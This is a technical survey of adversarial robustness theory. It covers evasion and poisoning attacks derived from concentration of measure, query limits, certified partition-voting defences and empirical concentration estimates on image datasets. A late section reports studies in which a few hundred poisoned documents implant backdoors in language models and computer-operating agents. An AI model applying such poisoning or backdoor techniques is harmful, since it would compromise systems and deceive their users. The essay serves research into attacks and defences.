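The proof uses strings of n bits, written as +1 and −1. The defender secretly picks a random weight of +1 or −1 for each position, and the classifier errs whenever the weighted sum is zero or less. About half of all strings are errors. For a typical correctly classified string, the sum is around √n, so changing about √n well-chosen positions is enough to cause an error. But the attacker doesn't know the weights, so the effects of their changes on the sum mostly cancel. Even a guess that changes many more than √n positions has a negligible chance of working.

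This defeats any efficient attacker who stays fairly close to the original and has to choose all the queries in advance. It also defeats one who chooses queries as the answers arrive but submits only pictures within the budget. Until that attacker succeeds, every answer is "no error", so the attacker could have assumed those answers and written the same list of queries in advance.

MUCIO avoids the problem because most of its random completions are far from the original. The attacker uses them to measure how much one pixel matters across the whole space, then applies that knowledge near the original. An evasion attack can therefore end with a small change even though nearly all its queries looked like unrelated pictures. A defender who watches only for queries close to a known picture would miss most of the early queries.

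### What a defence would have to break

The attacker uses h only to compute f, so a defence can affect the search only by changing which inputs are errors. If a defender adds a filter that cleans up pictures before classification, combines ten models, or trains on adversarial pictures, the resulting system is a new h. These defences may move or shrink the error region, but the search works on any region that is still large enough. Defences that make gradients useless don't help, since the attacker never computes a gradient.

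A defence can only escape if at least one of the premises fails:

- **Initial error.** The classifier must err on a non-negligible share of untouched inputs, at least one over some fixed power of n.
- **Distribution.** The coordinates must be independent, or the data must come from another space for which someone has proved computational concentration.
- **Budget and distance.** The attacker must be able to change on the order of √n coordinates, or as much as the theorem requires in another distance.
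- **Oracles.** The attacker must be able to look up true labels and draw fresh samples, as well as query the classifier.
- **A forced answer.** The classifier must label every input. If it may refuse, an input in the old error region no longer has to produce a mistake, and *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) builds a task around that possibility.

Independence matters because it lets the attacker change one part of an input without changing the others. Both attacks also work on sequences whose parts depend on one another, such as the messages in a coin-tossing protocol, but there the process generates the later parts afresh after each change. Nothing regenerates the rest of a photograph in this way. If the attacker darkens one pixel and then draws the rest to match, the final picture may differ from the original almost everywhere, even though the attacker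 intervened only a few times. Etesami and colleagues therefore say that their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

The oracle for true labels is less essential than it looks because, as Mahloujifar and Mahmoody point out, the same search can aim for a change of prediction. The attacker replaces "h is wrong" with "h gives label 7" and needs only h and the sampler. Without true labels, the attacker can't be sure that the new prediction is a mistake, but this hardly matters if the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. Keeping true labels secret is therefore a poor defence for images of digits.

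### Limits on queries

The theorems allow any polynomial number of queries. They don't cover a service that answers only a hundred queries per user, so they don't show how much protection such a limit gives.

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. It counts the queries this attacker needs to do at least half as much damage as someone who knows the classifier completely. The attacker makes all its queries first and must then have an attack ready for every input, whereas MUCIO makes new queries for each picture.

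The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on how the classifier learned. In one task, the data lie on two parallel line segments, one for each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, has a jagged boundary on this task. Knowing one stretch of the boundary tells the attacker almost nothing about a distant stretch, so the attack takes a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. If the boundary is a straight line instead, the attacker can find two points on it by repeated halving, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

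Głuch and Urbanke also studied the concentric spheres problem of Gilmer and colleagues. For a simplified version in which the errors form a single cap, they prove the attacker needs at least on the order of d queries in d dimensions. Against the real network, they expect about d² queries to be enough, or around 250,000 in 500 dimensions, because about that many numbers describe the network's boundary.

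Other guarantees in the paper are much smaller. Under one of them, more accurate classifiers take more queries to attack, provided that training is about equally unlikely to go wrong at every point near the data. But the guaranteed minimum grows only logarithmically as the error rate falls. If the classifier errs on 1% of inputs and a fully informed attacker could raise that to 50%, the minimum is only about four queries. With an error rate of one in a billion, it is about 27.

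They also describe a universal defence, which adds randomness to any accurate classifier and at most doubles its error. It forces the attacker to make at least about

(distance between the classes) / (√d × size of the attack)

queries. To force 100 queries in 784 dimensions, the attack must be no larger than about 1/2,800 of the distance between the classes, ignoring constants. Few attackers would accept such a small budget.

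Głuch and Urbanke write that a practical defence forcing exponentially many queries "would arguably solve the adversarial robustness problem". MUCIO rules out such a defence when the coordinates are independent, the attacker may change on the order of √n of them, and a fixed classifier errs often enough, because a polynomial number of queries per picture then suffices. These theorems do not rule it out in other settings.

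*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) uses a stricter definition, in which the attacker must find an adversarial example whenever one exists. It shows that, for some attackers of this kind, if the attacker needs few queries, then a robust classifier can be learned from few training examples.

I doubt that query limits alone will protect real systems. The lower bounds apply only to an attacker who doesn't know the training examples. An attacker who knows them can train an identical copy of the classifier if the learning algorithm uses no randomness, then attack the copy without sending any queries to the original. Even an imperfect copy can be enough, as Papernot and colleagues showed with their substitute model.

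### Randomized answers

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody treat the classifier as a fixed function, so that every picture is either an error or not. Some defences instead draw new random numbers for each query, and may answer the same picture differently each time. (A random number chosen once, during training, doesn't count. The finished classifier is then a fixed function like any other.)

The theorem as stated can fail if the classifier uses fresh randomness. Suppose a classifier gives the right label with probability 99% and a wrong one with probability 1%, independently, on every picture. Its initial error of 1% is large enough for the attack. But every picture is equally likely to be misclassified, so the attacker can't raise the error above 1% by changing the picture.

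However, this defender already has a nearly perfect classifier, because submitting each picture 100 times and taking the most common answer removes almost all mistakes. The attack therefore fails on this example for the same reason that it fails on a classifier with no errors.

In general, randomness can reduce the attacker's success from nearly always to about half the time, but no further unless the defender could also have built a nearly error-free classifier. If the pictures on which the randomized classifier is wrong at least half the time have non-negligible probability, the attacker can treat them as the error region, test whether a picture is in it by submitting that picture repeatedly, and run MUCIO as before. For almost every starting picture, the search then ends at a nearby picture in that region. (Etesami and colleagues use the same one-half cut-off in their proof for Gaussian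 inputs.) If such pictures have negligible probability, a majority vote over repeated runs of the classifier is almost never wrong on untouched data.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) reaches a related conclusion from the defender's side. It replaces a randomized classifier's fresh random numbers with a list drawn in advance, and takes a majority vote over the outputs they produce. If the list is long enough, the resulting fixed classifier has an adversarial loss closely related to the randomized one's.

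A reduction by half would still be worth having, and some evidence suggests that randomness helps in practice. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argue that for any fixed classifier there is a randomized one that does better against strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, their randomized defence kept 55% accuracy under an attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training. The attacker still succeeded on nearly half the photographs. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that on untouched inputs the best fixed classifiers do as well as the best randomized ones.

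## The poisoning attack on any learning algorithm

The evasion attack requires inputs whose coordinates are independent, and the pixels of a photograph are not. The poisoning attack instead requires training examples that are independent of each other, which researchers routinely assume when they analyse learning algorithms. The theorem therefore applies to any data, including photographs and medical scans, as long as each example is drawn independently from the same source.

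### The training set as a single input

A training set of m labeled pictures can be treated as one input with m coordinates, each a whole picture with its label. If the labeled pictures are drawn independently, this input follows a product distribution, no matter how strongly the pixels within each picture depend on one another. Mahloujifar and colleagues could therefore apply Talagrand's inequality to training sets as they had applied it to pixels.

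The error region now becomes a set of bad training sets, from which the learner L produces a hypothesis h with some property the attacker wants. The attacker may choose any property that it can check by examining h. The theorems single out two quantities:

- Chosen-instance error is the probability, over random training sets, that h mislabels one particular input x. The attacker wants to raise it.
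- Confidence is the probability, over random training sets, that h has an error rate no higher than a stated threshold. The attacker wants to lower it.

Chosen-instance error is how often training produces a classifier that gets one particular input wrong, unlike the ordinary error rate, which covers many inputs. Suppose someone trains a digit classifier 100 times, each time on fresh examples, and 99 of the classifiers read a certain smudged 7 correctly. The chosen-instance error of that picture is about 1%. A very clear 1 might be read correctly every time, in which case the theorem provides no attack on it.

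Suppose that a bad property arises with probability ε when nobody interferes. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic learner, an attacker who replaces at most

√( m · ln(1/(εγ)) )

examples can make the property arise with probability at least 1 − γ. Every replacement is an example that the source could have produced, with its correct label. Some training sets are bad purely by chance, and concentration of measure places nearly every other training set close to one of them.

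The theorem extends to learners that use random numbers if the attacker defines the bad property on the training set itself. For example, a training set might count as bad if the learner mislabels x in at least half of its runs on that set.

### 679 examples out of 50,000

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. If the chosen-instance error on some test picture is 1%, the attacker can raise it to 99% by replacing √(50,000 · ln 10,000), or about 679, training pictures, which is 1.4% of the data. The attacker can lower confidence with the same number of replacements. If one training set in 100 leads to a classifier with more than 5% error, the attacker can make this happen 99 times in 100.

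The 679 is a cap on the replacements in any one attack. If the attacker may use more on some training sets and fewer on others, another bound in the same paper shows that about 340 on average are enough to make the mistake certain.

| Training examples | Replacements, from 1% to 99% | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 96 | 9.6% |
| 50,000 | about 679 | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | about 3,035 | 0.3% |
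| 1,000,000,000 | about 95,970 | 0.01% |

Collecting more data raises the number of examples the attacker must replace but lowers their share of the data, unless the extra data also make the bad event rarer.

### Finding the replacements

This existence proof describes an offline attacker, who sees the whole training set before changing anything. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody gave an efficient attack that is also online: the attacker decides whether to change each example as it arrives, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones. Such an attacker could poison the data while the defender is still collecting it.

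The poisoning attack makes the same single pass as the evasion attack, but over training examples instead of pixels. Each random completion is now a whole training set, and the attacker has to train a classifier on it to check for the bad property. When the target is a high error rate, the attacker can only estimate that rate from a sample, so the theorem for the efficient attack allows a small margin. With a threshold of 5%, it guarantees an error of at least 4.95%.

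The efficient attack has the same weak budget as its evasion counterpart. For 50,000 examples and an initial chance of 1%, the guarantee is about 103,000 replacements, which is more than the whole data set. The guarantee is meaningful only when the initial chance exceeds about 2.1%. MUCIO, the algorithm of Etesami and colleagues, restores the idealized average of about 679 replacements.

Retraining makes both attacks impractical, because each query to the learner is a complete training run. MUCIO's threshold in this example is about 1.4% of the current running chance. To measure a 1% chance that precisely, the attacker would have to train about 540,000 classifiers, which takes about a year at one minute each. Those runs produce only one estimate, at the start of the pass. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's bound on the running time grows with m¹², which is about 2 × 10⁵⁶ here, before the other factors.

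### Choosing which examples to replace

In 2017 and 2018, Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Diochnos had studied a weaker attacker. In their p-tampering attacks, the attacker gains control of each incoming example independently with probability p and may replace it with another correctly labelled one. This is a special case of the malicious noise model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. The attacks run in polynomial time, but when the initial error is constant, they guarantee only an increase proportional to p. Raising the error to 50% therefore requires controlling a constant fraction of the data, however large the training set is.

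Tampering with only about √m examples, instead of a fixed fraction of the data, depends on letting the attacker choose which examples to change. If a learner bases its whole decision on one example, a p-tampering attacker reaches that example with probability p, so no attack guarantee that covers all learners can be much higher than p. An attacker who can choose which examples to change can replace that one every time.

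### Average error and rare events

The attack seems to conflict with robust statistics, the study of how to draw reliable conclusions from partly corrupted data. In 2016, Diakonikolas et al. and Lai et al. published efficient methods for estimating features of a high-dimensional distribution, such as its mean, from poisoned samples, with an error that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Later researchers used similar ideas to train classifiers with a bounded error rate.

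Etesami and colleagues explain that the results are compatible because these defences estimate the parameters of a distribution or limit a classifier's average error, while the attack raises the probability of a yes-or-no event. Suppose a robust learner guarantees at most 3% error even after 679 replacements. It may still misclassify 300 of 10,000 test pictures, and an attacker targeting one picture only needs it to be among those 300.

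"More than 3% error" is also a yes-or-no event, though, so the theorem should apply to the guarantee itself. It does, and it shows what such a guarantee requires. If an attacker can replace 2,500 of 50,000 examples and still can't make the event 99% likely, then its probability without an attack must have been below

100 · exp(−2,500²/50,000)

which is about 5 × 10⁻⁵³. A learner can withstand 5% poisoning only if the bad event practically never happens on clean data. An average over 50,000 examples can be that stable. The label of one borderline picture usually isn't.

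Experiments on language models also separate average damage from targeted damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that when models train on partly corrupted text, their predictions of clean text worsen roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction. This measures average damage, which can be small even when the model has learned to fail in one situation that the attacker chose.

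### Voting among separately trained models

To protect individual predictions, a defender can train many classifiers on separate parts of the data and let them vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turned this idea into a defence with certificates. A hash function, which computes a number from an example's own content, assigns each training example to one of k parts. The defender trains one classifier on each part and predicts the class with the most votes.

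If the attacker inserts or deletes an example, only one part changes, so at most one vote changes. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the lead narrows by two. The prediction therefore stays the same under any number of insertions and deletions up to half the lead, apart from a small correction for ties. The certificate needs no assumption about where the data came from or how the classifiers learn, except that training must be deterministic. Levine and Feizi made training deterministic by sorting each part and fixing the random seeds.

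A replacement counts as two changes under this scheme, because the old example leaves one part and the new one may land in another. If the attacker can only replace examples in place, as in the poisoning theorem, the defender can divide the list by position instead. Each replacement then affects only one part, so the certificate covers twice as many replacements.

In an idealized case, 50,000 examples are divided by position into 250 blocks of 200. A certain picture has two possible labels, and a voter trained on a random block gets it wrong with probability 0.3. The votes are independent because the blocks share no examples. A typical vote is 175 to 75, and this lead of 100 certifies about 50 replacements. With the hash function, it would certify 25.

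The poisoning theorem still applies, because the 250 voters together form one deterministic learner. But this learner fails only if at least half of the voters are wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent quantities strays from its expected value, puts the probability of that at no more than

exp(−2 · 250 · 0.2²) = e⁻²⁰

or about 2 in a billion. Compared with an initial chance of 1%, this raises MUCIO's idealized average from 679 replacements to about 1,414. The existence theorem's budget rises from 679 to about 1,109. The defence works by shrinking the initial failure probability, and the theorem's premises otherwise all hold.

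The attack's running time increases more than its budget. An attacker who treats the whole ensemble as a black box would have to train it about 500 million times to see one failure. An attacker who knows how the ensemble works can avoid this by studying the voters one at a time, since each voter's 30% chance of error is easy to measure.

That attacker also needs fewer replacements. The average bound of Mahloujifar and colleagues implies that, for a random block of 200 examples, making its voter get the picture wrong takes at most about 11 replacements on average. For voters that start out correct, the average is at most 16. The attacker has to turn 51 of the 175 correct voters, so about 800 replacements are enough in a typical vote. The smallest successful attack is between the 50 replacements that the certificate covers and those 800.

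### Escaping the square root

The √m in the poisoning theorem assumes that the initial failure chance stays fixed as the data grow, but a voting defence can make it fall. Suppose the defender in the idealized case collects 50 million examples and keeps 200 examples in each block, which gives 250,000 voters. A typical vote is then certified to withstand about 50,000 replaced examples, whereas the theorem's attack would need about 21,500 against a learner with a 1% failure chance.

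The two numbers don't conflict because the ensemble's failure chance is now at most e⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. With that chance in the formula, the theorem's budget becomes about a million replacements, or 2% of the data. At both sizes, the certificate covers 0.1% of the data and the theorem's budget stays near 2%. Both grow in proportion to m, so a larger training set no longer helps the attacker.

This requires a learner that does better than chance on the attacked picture after training on only 200 examples. If a task needs thousands of examples before a classifier becomes useful, the defender can train far fewer voters and certify far fewer changes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on robustness to poisoning. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

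### Results on real pictures

Levine and Feizi tested the defence on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 43-class set of German traffic signs. The median certificate in the table is the number of insertions and deletions at which half of the test pictures still have a correct, certified prediction. Halving it gives the number of replacements.

| Data | Voters | Examples per voter | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
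|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

MNIST digits are easy enough that a network trained on 20 pictures is right about half the time, and 3,000 such networks voting together are right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the defence loses a lot of accuracy and provides very little protection. With 250 voters, it misclassifies almost half of the pictures, and its median certificate covers only two replacements, compared with 25 in the idealized case. With 1,000 voters, it classifies fewer than half of the pictures correctly, so there is no median certificate.

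The idealized case assumed that each voter classifies the picture correctly 70% of the time. On CIFAR-10, most voters get many of the same pictures wrong, whichever examples they train on. Voting removes mistakes caused by an unlucky draw of training data, but it reinforces mistakes that most voters share.

Levine and Feizi also built a version for attackers who can change only labels. Each voter can train on all the pictures but only its own share of the labels. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 voters reached 89.02% accuracy with a median certificate of 392 changed labels. Those certificates do not protect against the attacker in the poisoning theorem, who also replaces the pictures and labels every replacement correctly.

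### Later partition defences

Much of the later work tries to get larger certificates from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains each voter on more data by assigning each example to several voters in a planned way. Other defences use bagging, which trains the voters on random, overlapping samples, so their guarantees may hold only with high probability. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting can also protect against backdoors, in which poisoned training data make a model misbehave when an input contains a trigger. This protection assumes that the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

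The usual certificate treats each voter as a black box and makes the worst-case assumption that a single altered example can change its vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) analyzes the voters' internals to compute exactly how many changed labels a prediction can withstand.

Levine and Feizi's certificates also assume that the attacker can poison the training data differently for each test picture, using the full budget each time. A real attacker poisons the data once, and the same poisoned data affects every prediction. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) therefore certifies how many predictions in a group are robust to a single attack within the budget. It also applies partition voting to models that write text.

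*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of connected items, where the examples aren't independent. The defender only has to ensure that each poisoned label or connection affects few voters. The poisoning theorem assumes a product distribution, which examples that depend on one another don't have, so the defence needs weaker assumptions than the attack here.

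### How many poisoned examples real models take

Recent experiments suggest that poisoning a large language model can take far fewer examples than the theorem's budget. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tried to implant a backdoor that made them produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents worked at every size, while 100 did not. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so a requirement proportional to √m would have risen more than fourfold. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning, success also depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

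These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives a number of replacements that is enough to poison any learner, though particular learners may need far fewer. A backdoor attacker also plants false examples and relies on a trigger in the test input, whereas the theorem's attacker uses only correctly labelled examples and doesn't change the test input.

In a second experiment, reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train computer-operating models of three sizes. In their most effective setting, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. The largest model remained vulnerable, though less so, when the poisoned share fell to 1 part in 200,000. Every model trained on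 the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show how the number of poisoned examples an attack needs changes with the size of the training set.

A voting defence can certify predictions against more poisoned documents as the training data grows, so it should suit attacks that use a constant number of them. But certifying a prediction against 250 inserted documents requires the winning answer to lead by about 500 votes. The defender would have to train at least 500 separate language models, each on a small fraction of the text, and run all of them for every answer.

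## Measurements of whether image data meet the proof's conditions

The pixels of a photograph aren't independent, but photographs could still be concentrated enough for the existence proof to apply. Since 2019 researchers have measured concentration in several standard image collections, and they found hardly any at the attack sizes that most image defences target.

### A ceiling for every imperfect classifier

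Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned the existence proof into a quantity that one can estimate. For an initial error ε and a budget b, let

h(ε, b) = min { P(S_b) : P(S) ≥ ε }

The quantity h(ε, b) is the smallest share of the data that a set can hold after expansion if it held at least ε before. No classifier with an error of at least ε can have an adversarial risk below h(ε, b). The intrinsic robustness of the task is 1 − h(ε, b), the highest robustness that any classifier with at least that much error can have. For example, if every set holding 5% of the images expands to at least 60%, no classifier with 5% error can be more than 40% robust.

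This ceiling is exact because any set can be an error region. If S is the set that expands least, a classifier that gives the true label outside S and a wrong label inside it has adversarial risk h(ε, b).

Nobody can compute h for real pictures, because nobody knows their exact distribution and there are far too many sets to try. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore replaced the distribution with a sample and searched only among sets of a simple shape. Without that restriction, the search could choose a set made of tiny regions, each around one picture, that together cover 5% of the sample. Hardly any two photographs match to within a few brightness levels in every pixel, so the expanded regions would still contain only 5% of the sample, and we would learn nothing about new pictures. Results for sets defined by neural networks also failed to carry over from the search sample to new pictures.

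Apart from sampling error, such a search can only overestimate h. If it finds a set that grows from 5% to 18%, the set that grows least reaches 18% or less. A low result is therefore strong evidence against concentration, but a high result may only mean that the search used the wrong shapes.

### Boxes and half-spaces

For the maximum norm, Mahloujifar and colleagues found dense clusters of pictures, covered them with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. On CIFAR-10, one such region held 5.9% of the test pictures. The share rose to 18.1% after including pictures that could be moved into the region by changing each colour value by up to 8/255 of its full range.

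They compared their regions with classifiers that Aleksander Madry's group had trained to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, attacks raised the classifier's error from 12.7% to 53%. A region that started slightly larger than the classifier's initial error grew only to 29%, so concentration couldn't explain the classifier's weakness. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, attacks raised the classifier's error to 10.7% and the best region grew to 8.3%, so the classifier seemed to have nearly reached the limit set by concentration.

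*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) showed that an earlier search had not found the sets that expand most slowly. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, meaning all the pictures x for which a weighted sum w·x is below some cut-off. For Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction, half-spaces expand more slowly under Euclidean distance than any other sets of the same size. The paper extended the inequality behind this result to other Gaussian distributions and other distances, including the maximum norm.

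Half-spaces are also easy to expand. An attacker who may change every pixel by b can change w·x by at most

b · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The search therefore looks for weights w for which w·x varies widely between pictures but the sum of the weights' absolute values is small. It starts from the directions in which the pictures vary most, raises the weights to various powers, and keeps the half-space that grows least.

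To check the method, Prescott and colleagues ran it on 30,000 samples of 784 independent Gaussian numbers, where the true answer is

h(ε, b) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(ε) + b )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. With ε = 5% and b = 1, this gives 25.95%. The half-space search returned 26.4%, and the box search returned 89.8%.

The table shows how much of the test data was inside the regions after they were expanded. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

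| Data | Minimum initial error | Budget per pixel value | After expansion, boxes | After expansion, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.35% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.75% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.4 | 9.9% | 1.98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
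| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Expanding the half-space by 8/255 raised its share of the CIFAR-10 test pictures from 5.2% to 6.3%. For a classifier with about 5% error, concentration therefore makes at most about one extra percentage point of risk unavoidable, and the ceiling on robustness is at least 93.7%.

The earlier example of a classifier that errs only when the top-left pixel is dark shows why the numbers are so low. Suppose that pixel's brightness is roughly Gaussian across photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the classifier errs on the 5% of photographs where it is darkest. A change of 8/255 is about an eighth of a standard deviation, so an attacker can raise the error only to about 6.4%.

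Results for Euclidean distance are similar. Mahloujifar and colleagues used regions made of balls. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.49, one region grew from 5.1% to 5.8%. On MNIST, with a budget of 1.5, another grew from 1.1% to 2.1%. The strongest defence they compared with the MNIST region had about the same initial error, but attacks on that defence succeeded on 20% of the digits.

### A classifier that nobody may be able to train

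These results show that concentration isn't a barrier at the budgets tested, but they don't produce a robust classifier. The classifier behind each number gives the true label everywhere outside a chosen region, so building it requires already knowing the true labels. Prescott and colleagues say that such a classifier may or may not be learnable.

It would also make strange mistakes, failing on clear pictures with a dark corner while recognising every ambiguous animal in CIFAR-10. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) makes this objection using two overlapping Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The region that expands least is a half-space at the far end of one cluster, well away from the boundary between the classes. It contains the points that are easiest to classify. A trained classifier is more likely to err near the boundary, but h doesn't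 reflect this because its definition doesn't involve the labels.

They therefore required the error region to contain pictures that people find ambiguous. Another group had already collected labels from many people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. From these, Zhang and Evans gave each picture a label uncertainty:

1 − (share choosing the official label) + (share choosing the most popular other label)

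If an image's official label is "cat", and 90% of people call it a cat while 10% call it a dog, its label uncertainty is 0.2. The uncertainty is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label, 1 when another label is as popular as the official one, and 2 when everyone agrees on a different label.

More than 80% of the test pictures have an uncertainty score below 0.1, and the average for the whole test set is also below 0.1. The pictures that leading robust models got wrong had an average score between 0.17 and 0.23. Zhang and Evans repeated the search for slowly expanding regions, accepting only regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17.

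For a classifier with 8% error and a budget of 8/255, requiring errors to fall on ambiguous pictures lowered the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy from about 90% to about 82%. The best trained model at the time reached 66%, which was 34 points short of perfect robustness. Ordinary errors accounted for about 8 of those points, concentration for 2, and the ambiguity requirement for 8. The remaining 16 had some other cause.

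The true ceiling may be higher than 82%, because the search can still overestimate how much the best region expands. The threshold of 0.17 also comes from existing models, so the ceiling would not apply to a future classifier that made its mistakes on clearer pictures, although it's hard to see how anyone would train one with the same error rate.

When Zhang and Evans let one robust model skip the 2% of pictures with the most uncertain labels, its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Skipping that many pictures could have raised it to at most 60.7%, if the model had failed on all of them. However, the test used people's labels to decide which pictures to skip, and a deployed classifier wouldn't have those labels.

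### Estimates from image generators

Fawzi and colleagues studied the distribution of pictures another way, by replacing it with an image generator. Their theorem proves an upper limit on robustness, whereas a search among sample pictures shows only that the limit can't be lower than some value. However, the proven limit applies to generated pictures, which may differ from real ones.

In Fawzi and colleagues' main theorem, the attacker may only use pictures that the generator could produce, but this restriction makes little difference. They modify any classifier so that it first replaces its input with the nearest picture the generator can produce. For the modified classifier, the nearest successful attack of any kind is at least half as far away as the nearest one among the generator's pictures. The theorem's limit on robustness gets tighter as the number of equally common classes grows,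 since each class then has more wrong labels nearby.

A single smooth generator tends to blend one class into another, which suits some data badly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, instead allowed a separate generator for each class. Suppose that, near almost every starting point, moving the random numbers by a distance of 1 moves the picture by at most L. If a classifier errs on a share ε of every class, its adversarial risk is at least about

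Φ( Φ⁻¹(ε) + b/L )

This bound is the Gaussian formula with the budget b divided by L. With 5% error and b = L, the risk is at least 26%, so robustness can't exceed about 74%. With b = L/10, the lower bound on the risk is only about 6%. How much such a theorem limits defences therefore depends on how sharply the generator's pictures change as its input changes.

Zhang and colleagues measured this for generators trained on MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then trained robust classifiers on the generated pictures. The classifiers fell well short of the limits. Like the searches, the generator studies therefore show that current models are much less robust than concentration forces them to be.

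### Localized data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what data must look like for a robust classifier to exist at all. Their answer uses a property that they call "concentration" but that differs from concentration of measure. Later papers call it localization. A class in n dimensions is localized if some set S holds nearly all of its probability but has a volume of at most

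C · e^(−an)

for some constant C and rate a. Natural images plausibly have this property, since a picture made of random pixel values almost never looks like anything.

Pal and colleagues prove that localization is necessary for robustness. Suppose the data lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, and a classifier withstands Euclidean changes of up to b on nearly all inputs. Then, for at least one class, nearly all of the data must lie more than b inside the region the classifier gives that label. Removing a layer of thickness b from any region in the ball leaves at most (1 − b)ⁿ of its volume. With b = 0.1 and n = 784, nearly all of the class must therefore fit into at most about 10⁻³⁶ of the region's volume.

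Localization alone isn't sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition, which requires that hardly any of a class lie within 2b of the sets that hold the other classes. A robust classifier then exists, which assigns each class's label to that class's set and to everything within b of it, leaving out any overlaps. Its risk under attack, in the corrupted-instance sense, is at most the share of a class that lies outside its own set plus the share that lies within 2b of the other classes' sets.

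The subspace example has two classes in a cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. In one class, the first coordinate is almost exactly 0 and the others are uniform. In the other class, the second coordinate is almost exactly 0. Each class fills a thin slab, and the slabs cross. A classifier can withstand Euclidean changes of size b everywhere except near the crossing, so its risk is only about 2b, or about 2% when b = 0.01.

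Pal and colleagues also built a practical classifier for data that lie near several such flat subspaces. It reconstructs the input from a small number of training examples and takes a vote among their labels. The certificate is a flat-faced region around the input in which the classifier keeps using the same examples. This region extends much farther in some directions than in others. On MNIST, it included changes that defeated a classifier protected by randomized smoothing, a standard way of obtaining certificates. However, real digits fit flat subspaces only roughly, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that other data may not fit them at all.

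### Localization does not rule out concentration

Data can be localized and concentrated at the same time. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) distinguishes the two properties using images whose n pixels are independent and uniform between 0 and a. If a is below 1, the volume of the data is aⁿ, which vanishes as n grows, so the data are strongly localized. But the Hamming distance between two images doesn't depend on a, so the data are just as concentrated as when a is 1.

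Shafahi and colleagues' 2018 bound depends on the highest density of a class, so it guarantees nothing for strongly localized data. The 2018 existence theorem for error regions doesn't involve density, so for independent pixels its budget is 85 changes whatever the value of a.

Separation between classes weakens the existence theorem. If half of the data lie in one class and a gap wider than b surrounds it, expanding that class by b reaches none of the other half, so the data as a whole are not concentrated at that budget. Each class may still be concentrated on its own. Expanding a small error region inside a class by b can then cover most of that class, so a robust classifier has to make almost no errors there.

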